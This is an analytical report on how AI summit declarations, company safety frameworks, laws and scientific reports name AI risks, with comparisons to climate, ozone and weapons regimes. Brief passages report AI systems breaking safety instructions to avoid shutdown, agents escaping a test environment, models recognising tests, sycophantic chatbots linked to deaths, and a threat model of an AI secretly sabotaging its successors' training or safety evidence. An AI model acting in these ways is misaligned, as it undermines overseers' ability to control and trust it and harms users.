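Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration of progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". It also lets the company justify deploying a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. The companies may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed, but the Seoul commitments required them to tell the public.

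### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pausing if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

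Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to follow them only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Anthropic also added public safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

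Anthropic's new policy still meets much of the Seoul text. It has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research, and it lists safeguards for each. But it conflicts with the fourth step, in which the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. They made no exception for a company whose competitors were less careful. Anthropic now intends to decide whether a model's risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits", so a model that fails the Seoul test could still be acceptable if its benefits were large enough.

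Anthropic could reply that the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach, and that it met their terms by explaining itself at length. That is a fair reading, since the clause on changes refers to every numbered paragraph, including the one on stopping. But if a company may drop even the promise to stop as long as it gives reasons, the commitments only require companies to explain what they do.

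Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

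Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus towards competitiveness. Some safeguards at the higher levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

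The earlier pledge was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Stelling and colleagues quote the older version to the same effect. Even so, Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on a widely read AI blog, that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and he asked why any other company should now make such commitments.

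Both sides have a point, but the collective action argument is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which were meant to solve that problem by having the leading companies promise the same thing at the same time. Anthropic's reasoning implies that it did not count on the other signatories to keep their word. That was a reasonable judgement given the gaps in the other frameworks, but acting on it gave Anthropic's rivals a reason to do the same.

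Version 3.0 also describes a threat that METR's summary of the previous version did not include. An AI system with wide access inside a company could secretly interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence on whether they are safe. Most frameworks describe loss of control less concretely. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same version. It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026, when version 3.3 took effect.

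### New promises in New Delhi and Washington

Companies at the New Delhi summit made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Under the first, companies will help produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies and governments will develop data and tests to show how well AI systems work in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect, while remaining free to choose their own tools and methods.

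Neither promise includes a threshold or specifies a case in which a company would hold back a model, but both could help to reveal harm. Governments in Paris had complained that too little was known about AI and work, and data from the companies could fill part of that gap. The safety institutes' own tests had found that safeguards are often weaker outside English. But the second promise, as described, is mainly about good performance for diverse users, so a company could fulfil it without testing any safeguards.

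The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, but it concerns how companies supervise themselves, through internal controls and outside auditors. This is closer to the Seoul commitments, and it addresses a weakness in company frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Only G42 and Anthropic had firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their own policies, and Anthropic's reviewers were to check procedure, not results. But if a company's policy leaves out loss of control, a review of whether the company followed it won't reveal anything about that risk.

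### From voluntary frameworks to law

Lawmakers have since removed some of the companies' freedom to choose. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can show that they meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. According to METR, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies with frameworks to cover all four.

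According to the passage METR quotes, signatories of the code also have to define measurable levels for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

California's law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by scale and cause. It covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. On the naming scale, this definition is "specific" for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. No summit declaration was specific on all three, and none put a figure on the harm.

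Large developers in California must write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fines make the promises enforceable, but they may also tempt companies to keep them vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise that says only what it "may consider". New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI. Anthropic says New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

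There is fairly good evidence that these rules grew out of the companies' frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the EU, California and New York rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, though it makes the company's own policy look good. The rules also share the frameworks' basic design, in which a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides in advance what to do when a model reaches them.

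The evidence that the Seoul pledge itself influenced lawmakers is weaker. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, so lawmakers could have copied the idea without Seoul. The summit probably helped by spreading the practice from a few companies to twelve, across several countries, which makes it easier for legislators to require it of every company.

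The lists of risks must have come from somewhere else, because the companies' text at Seoul contained none. They most likely came from the frameworks and the wider research on AI risk, though the Seoul ministers' statement may also have helped. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that the AI Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), often sets the standard for companies as "at least the state of the art", but experts do not yet agree on what that is.

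## Do the scientific reports on AI name risks that the declarations omit?

Governments have requested two series of scientific reports on AI, which describe nearly every danger that the summit declarations no longer mention. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other comes from a United Nations panel that published its first findings in July 2026. The experts who write these reports don't need government approval for what they say, which largely explains why they can be so specific but also means that governments can easily ignore them.

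### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a common account of what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting report. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in early February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi.

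Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so they could comment on passages about their own products. The writers had "full discretion" over the content and decided which comments to accept, while the government nominees gave "technical feedback only". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

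Britain has a larger role than other governments. It commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat. The other staff come from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A government that commissions a report can presumably end it or change its brief, even if it has no say over the wording.

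Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The countries were Mexico, New Zealand and every country that originally endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. China and India were therefore among them. The US government had backed the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back this one. Many American researchers still worked on it.

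Backing the report commits a government to much less than endorsing a declaration does. In a disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio himself. A government that nominated an adviser agreed to take part in a review of the evidence but remains free to reject every finding.

### Eight risks, with uneven evidence

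The 2026 edition has a section on each of eight risks, in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** fake content for fraud and other crimes, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks,** which come from widespread use: effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

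Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Their caution doesn't show that a novice could succeed. An attacker still needs materials, and the experts found it difficult to judge how much of an obstacle that remains.

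The experts had firmer evidence on cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. But the same tools help people repair software, and the experts were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise a test, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement on loss of control predates OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment.

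The findings on jobs are similarly tentative. Early studies found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses.

The experts acknowledged that their evidence was uneven. They had good data on harm from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, but relied on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. They named those dangers anyway because of what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

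The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 report, which covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as well. Bengio explained that his team decided, after consultation, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the new UN panel's work.

### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence.

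The secretary-general, António Guterres, held an open call and recommended a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. According to Inquirer Plus, a Philippine news service, three UN bodies concerned with telecommunications, digital technology and education reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

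By February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States had come to oppose the panel openly. It demanded a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two researchers from the United States and two from China.

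Other governments supported the panel. China asked it to treat help for countries with less capacity as a "core issue". Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest.

The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe evidence that matters to a decision but may not tell governments what to decide. For example, they could report that a chatbot's safeguards often fail in Swahili, but could not tell governments to ban the chatbot until its developer had fixed them.

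The panel is also restricted to the "non-military domain", so its members didn't assess autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. They concluded that they also had to leave out the malicious use of chemistry and biology where it concerns the military, which means their remit covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen but not an army that does the same. The Seoul ministers had similarly confined their weapons paragraph to non-state actors.

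### What the panel reported in July

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, less than four months after the panel's first meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They described the text as a "broad consensus" that no member had to support on every point. Their account of the process doesn't explain how they settled disagreements, which Britain had asked them to make public.

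The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No summit declaration since Bletchley has used the word "catastrophic". Members wrote that inexperienced people might use advanced systems to carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud, spread disinformation and misuse biotechnology. They also reported that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

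Their most detailed evidence concerns cybersecurity. An advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 as its engineers began to use such models. Both cases helped defenders, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

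The panel also named harms to individuals that the summit declarations do not specifically mention. It reported that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is spreading. Chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes have been linked to severe mental health crises, including deaths. Members warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", whereas governments in Paris had written only about market concentration.

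The experts said they couldn't reach a confident conclusion on several of these subjects. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological agent, but the extent of the danger "remain[s] poorly understood". The evidence on work is also mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

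The panel mostly followed its instruction not to prescribe. For example, it described a UN platform for talks between governments, developers and scientists as "one promising option". But it used language that clearly reads as advice in its findings on democracy, where it called a move from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it "the most urgent governance shift required".

### The same ten dangers, in reports and declaration

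The table applies the naming scale to both 2026 reports and to the declaration governments endorsed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. "No section" means that the International AI Safety Report has no section on the subject but may mention it in passing.

| Danger | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
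| Biological and chemical weapons | Specific | Absent | Specific |
| Cyberattack | Specific | Absent | Specific |
| Loss of control | Specific | Absent | Specific |
| Disinformation | Specific | Absent | Specific |
| Bias | No section | Absent | Specific |
| Privacy | No section | Absent | Specific |
| Jobs | Specific | Absent | Specific |
| Energy use | No section | Domain | Specific |
| Concentration of power | No section | Absent | Specific |
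| Military use | No section | Absent | Excluded by its mandate |

The International AI Safety Report describes in detail five risks that the declaration omits. The declaration mentions energy use, but the report doesn't cover it because Bengio and colleagues had dropped environmental effects from its scope. The UN panel covers every risk in the table except military use.

The gap was similar a year earlier. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, bias and privacy, none of which appear in the Paris statement. The two documents did overlap on information integrity, work and energy.

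The declaration is about 900 words long and the report more than 150 pages, so the declaration had no room for the experts' evidence. But it could have named the risks, since "cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control" is only seven words.

A better objection is that the two texts had different purposes. Governments asked Bengio's team to write about risks, while India organised a summit about the impact and spread of AI, so a reader shouldn't expect the same balance from both. But this doesn't explain why the declaration never mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, since the Seoul ministers also had a broad agenda and named two of the three.

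India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 report, so ignorance can't explain the omissions either. In it, he called safety and security "critical priorities" and praised the use of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The declaration that his government negotiated doesn't contain the words "safety" or "threshold". The foreword by the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, doesn't include the word "risk", although his government commissioned the report.

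The timing gave the report little chance to influence the declaration. The draft that the Council of the EU circulated about a week after the report came out already made no mention of risk. The drafters could have read the report by then, and many governments had seen it earlier through their nominees, but India may have settled the main points of its text even before those governments saw the report.

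### Why experts can write what governments leave out

A government can refuse to endorse a declaration because of one sentence, so the host has a reason to remove that sentence. An adviser who dislikes a sentence in the International AI Safety Report can object, but the writers may keep it. The UN panel needs broad agreement among its members, who don't represent their governments.

China has never endorsed a summit declaration that contains the word "weapon", yet it nominated an adviser to a report with a section on biological and chemical weapons. Nominating an adviser didn't require China to defend that section as its own position. Of the 29 countries that nominated advisers, 27 later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so largely the same governments were behind the report and the declaration, but the procedure differed. The US refused to support either expert group, and both published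 anyway.

Experts can also explain how uncertain a risk is. Bengio and colleagues could write that AI might help a novice build a weapon and then explain why nobody knows how much it would help. In a declaration, such a warning tends to appear without the explanation, so it may sound more certain than the evidence allows. Hedged wording like the Bletchley Declaration's can partly solve this problem.

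Governments still have a good deal of control over what experts write about, because they set the scope. The Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's scope before choosing any of its members. It can also reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The panel depends partly on donations, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation. A state that wants to keep a subject out of a scientific report has its best chance when governments negotiate the mandate.

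The two reports also share people and sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. The panel had a much broader membership and added many subjects, but its findings on weapons and loss of control are not fully independent confirmation of that report's findings.

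### No summit has to reply

The drawback of the experts' freedom is that governments can say a text they didn't approve doesn't bind them. Governments approve the summaries of climate assessments line by line, which makes the findings harder to disown. Neither AI report gets such approval, even though the UN panel's creators meant it to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is for the climate, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

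Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit came closest to responding to the reports. They noted the publication of the interim report and resolved to work together on future ones. They also recognised a need to turn "our collective understanding" into measures against severe risks. But they didn't commit to answering particular findings or explaining why they rejected any. Narayan wrote that the New Delhi summit would "showcase" the 2026 edition, but the summit's declaration doesn't mention it by name.

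The reports might still help governments that already want to name a danger. The Seoul ministers wrote the most specific passages in the series within days of receiving the interim report, although their statement doesn't show that they took the wording from it. The two later editions were longer and drew on more evidence, but governments at the summits that followed named much less. The willingness of the host and its main partners to name risks seems to matter more than the quality of the science.

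The UN resolution requires states, at most, to listen to the panel's findings, and doesn't require them to respond. The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting, and may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution doesn't mention the AI summits. It "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's work, but only in connection with building AI capacity.

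Guterres put the responsibility on governments when he launched the preliminary report, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). Knowing about the risks exposes governments to political pressure, but an opposition party or a newspaper has to apply it, and it is weaker than a legal or procedural duty. The Swiss members of parliament who want the Geneva summit to focus on extreme risks could cite either report.

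The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and Mila has announced that the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May, a month before the Geneva summit. Governments will probably have negotiated much of the Geneva text by then, as they had before the Paris and New Delhi summits, unless the Swiss start consultations on a draft late.

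## How do climate, ozone and weapons agreements decide what to name?

Over decades, governments have developed different methods for naming dangers outside AI. For climate change, they approve a summary of the science line by line, then negotiate separately over how to respond. For ozone, they list harmful chemicals in a treaty and set a legal limit for each. For biological and chemical weapons, they ban agents according to their intended purpose, so the ban also covers agents not yet invented. The AI summits use none of these methods, so a host can drop a danger from a declaration without changing any rule or duty.

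### How a sentence gets into a climate report

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published studies, usually in cycles of five to seven years, and does no research of its own. Governments elect the scientists who run it, approve the outline of each report and nominate authors. The authors then write a long report in chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers.

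Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), an observers' record of one IPCC meeting, describes three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, then by governments alone. The 2014 report on cutting emissions drew more than 38,000 comments in these rounds. Delegates from 107 countries then spent most of a week going through the summary line by line, with lead authors present to explain whether proposed changes still matched the evidence.

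Governments "accept" the chapters without discussing them line by line. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. After that, authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to make it consistent with the approved summary.

IPCC reports express confidence in their findings on a scale from very low to very high and, where a probability can be calculated, use fixed terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Governments can therefore approve a statement about a danger without claiming to be sure of it. The Bletchley Declaration expresses uncertainty only through "potential" and "may", which have no agreed meaning.

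One sentence in the 2014 summary shows how delegates bargain over wording. The draft attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted the sentence to cover four decades and proposed removing the words "fossil fuels". Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC chair, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of the panel's responsibility. Delegates eventually attributed about 78 per cent of the increase since 1970 to fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes, and added that the share was similar after 2000. Saudi Arabia got its longer period but approved a sentence that names fossil fuels as the main source.

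### What governments removed in 2014

Another dispute at the Berlin meeting ended differently. The drafters wanted to show how emissions had grown in each of the World Bank's four country income groups. They argued that income determined emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed.

The results were awkward for many governments. Industrialised countries had contributed most to climate change since the industrial revolution, but their emissions were levelling off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were rising fast. Pidcock (2014) explained in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* that the first finding implied rich countries owed more, and the second could weaken emerging economies' position in later negotiations. Governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris the following year, and negotiators were expected to quote the summary there.

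The objectors included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, according to David Victor, one of the report's authors, in National Geographic (2014). Some of their arguments had merit. Saudi Arabia pointed out in a formal note of "substantial reservation" that a country can move from one income group to another without any change in its emissions per person. Nine other countries supported the note, according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014). Other objectors complained that current income doesn't reflect history.

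A smaller group of delegates and authors argued about the categories for three days. On the last day, the authors offered to keep four roughly similar groups but remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote. Several countries still refused. With time running out, the meeting deleted four figures, three based on income groups and one on regions. The delegates then failed to agree on replacement text. The authors thought readers would learn nothing from phrases such as "some other countries", so they proposed deleting the related passages as well. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed two references to the chapters that contained the deleted material, and the meeting deleted those references too.

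The chapters kept everything. The blog post *Chapter 5 and the Summary for Policy Makers* (2014) pointed out that the Technical Summary, which the researchers write without government approval, did too. The journal *Science* published one of the deleted charts less than three months later.

The authors disagreed about how much damage this had done. Robert Stavins, who coordinated a chapter, was surprised at how freely governments insisted on changes for political reasons. Victor complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists agreed on. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the meeting, replied that the summary was still consistent with the underlying science. Navroz Dubash and two other authors defended government approval because it distinguishes the IPCC from "any number of technical reports".

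Edenhofer was probably right about accuracy, because delegates removed a true finding but didn't add a false one. Victor's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. The finding was sensitive because it mattered to the negotiations, so the procedure removed something policymakers had particular reason to know. But governments had accepted the chapters as balanced, so they couldn't dismiss the deleted findings as easily as they can the scientific reports on AI.

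Line-by-line approval is also slow and tiring. The 2023 session on the IPCC's synthesis report ended 49 hours late, which raised concerns about a "lack of inclusivity", according to the SDG Knowledge Hub. Small delegations often can't stay that long or work in shifts, so the delegations that remain have more say over the final sentences.

### Fossil fuels in climate summit texts

Approving a scientific finding doesn't commit a government to any policy. Governments negotiate policy at annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs. They decide by consensus, so any one of the nearly 200 participants can block a decision, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* noted. Even a well-established cause can be hard to name at these conferences, as the history of the words "fossil fuels" shows.

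| Conference | Wording on fossil fuels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | "phasedown of unabated coal power" and "phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" | Adopted |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" | Adopted |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | A reference to the "UAE Consensus", the Dubai outcome | Adopted |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | An indirect reference to the Dubai decision | Not adopted |

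The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change doesn't contain the words "fossil fuels". The first draft at the 2021 Glasgow climate summit called for "the phasing out of coal", according to Power Technology, and India was prominent among the countries that wanted weaker wording. The final text called for efforts towards the "phasedown" of "unabated" coal power. "Phasedown" implies less coal instead of none, and "unabated" exempts power stations that capture their emissions. NRI Digital reported that some delegates were unsure whether "requests" was stronger than "urges", which suggests that even experienced climate negotiators have no agreed ranking of commitment verbs.

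In Dubai, governments left out the word "phaseout" after a late dispute. The compromise is in the UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), the text that the conference president proposed for adoption. It "calls on Parties to contribute to" several global efforts "in a nationally determined manner", including the transition away from fossil fuels. The next paragraph recognises that "transitional fuels" can play a role, which most people took to mean natural gas. Sultan al-Jaber, the conference president, said governments had "language on fossil fuel in our final agreement for the first time ever", as quoted by S&P Global (2023). The Glasgow text had already named coal and fossil fuel subsidies, but Dubai was the first time governments had targeted fossil fuels as a whole.

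In the Dubai text, governments also note "with alarm and serious concern" the IPCC's finding that human activities have "unequivocally" caused about 1.1°C of warming. They could repeat this finding in a negotiated decision because they had already approved the IPCC's wording. No AI summit declaration repeats a finding from the International AI Safety Report in this way.

In Belém, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for the transition away from fossil fuels. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, a law firm's analysis, records that one draft had three options for including it and later drafts had none. Negotiators understood that Saudi Arabia and Russia, among others, would not accept the roadmap. According to de Carvalho (2025), in *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost*, the adopted text refers only to the "UAE Consensus", so readers have to look up the Dubai decision to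 find out that it concerns fossil fuels. The Paris AI statement treated loss of control in much the same way, by praising the earlier summits without repeating what they had said.

The roadmap went ahead outside the formal negotiations. Brazil, which presided over COP30, offered to write one itself, and the roadmap's supporters accepted, the climate news service Carbon Brief reported. The COP30 Presidency's *Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels Roadmap* (2026) appeared on 3 November 2026, after an open call that drew 267 contributions. It has no formal status, but a single sentence from 2023 was enough to justify writing it.

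The Antalya conference in November 2026 ended without a main political agreement. The last draft of the "Antalya Pact" acknowledged that warming was projected to exceed 1.5°C but didn't name fossil fuels, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). It still referred to carbon capture, which opponents said could justify continued production. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) listed the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations among those that rejected the draft. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, said some governments insisted on mentioning the transition while others "insisted that if it was mentioned, they would veto", quoted in Mint's *COP31 talks collapse*.

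Accounts differ on who was to blame. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group that blocked the wording on fossil fuels and describes a larger group that would not accept an outcome without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out and note that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite their own complaints about money. Both agree that the fossil fuel wording was decisive, though climate finance also divided the conference.

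In 2014, governments approved a scientific statement that fossil fuels were the main source of rising emissions. Twelve years later, some of them still wouldn't allow a political text to say that the world should move away from those fuels. Agreement on the science can help governments name a danger, as it did in Dubai, but they can still refuse to name it later.

The comparison also makes the recent AI declarations harder to excuse. One government can block a sentence at a climate conference, but a government that dislikes an AI summit's text can only decline to endorse it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, and the rest can still publish it. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi therefore had more freedom to name dangers than the hosts in Belém and Antalya did, although they might have lost endorsers by using it.

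### Ozone: a chemical on the list comes with a limit

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, help destroy this layer. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that every UN member state has since joined. Its annexes name each controlled substance. The original annex listed five CFCs and three halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

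The annex also gives each substance a value for how much ozone it destroys compared with the same weight of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a value of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. Each government multiplies its tonnes of each substance by that value and adds up the results for the group, and the treaty limits the total. Governments must also report their figures every year and restrict trade in the listed substances with countries outside the treaty.

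The limits on CFCs began modestly. Under the 1987 text, industrialised countries had to freeze consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. In London in 1990, the parties decided to end production and consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to January 1996, with exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a fund to help them switch.

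The parties could act this quickly because CFCs were already on the list. The treaty calls a change to the limits on a listed substance an "adjustment", and no parliament has to ratify one. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail they may decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notification and binds every party, even one that voted against it.

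Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This takes much longer, as it did for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies replaced CFCs with HFCs because HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, several island states proposed controlling them. The parties didn't agree until October 2016, in Kigali, and the amendment took effect at the start of 2019. It lists 18 HFCs and requires most industrialised countries to cut them by 85 per cent by 2036.

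Expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions. The treaty requires the parties to reassess their control measures at least every four years, using reports from separate panels on the science of ozone, the effects of its loss, and the available technology and its costs. The technology panel is especially useful because it can tell governments whether a substitute exists for a particular use.

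Governments don't approve the ozone panels' reports line by line. The panels' experts are about as free as those who write the International AI Safety Report, but the panels' work has had far more effect on policy. A scientific report can therefore matter without governments approving every sentence. The ozone panels report to governments that have already agreed to reconsider their limits on a fixed schedule, whereas the AI summits have no limits to reconsider and no duty to respond.

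The ozone case also weakens the argument that governments should wait for certainty before naming risks. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists hadn't yet settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The governments named the suspected chemicals anyway, set weak limits and gave themselves an easy way to tighten them. The annexes alone don't explain the treaty's success, because governments also had other advantages, including a small number of CFC producers and substitutes that industry could develop fairly quickly.

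### Weapons: banning what an agent is for

If a weapons treaty lists the agents it bans, an attacker can look for one that isn't on the list. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, therefore has no list. States may never develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production.

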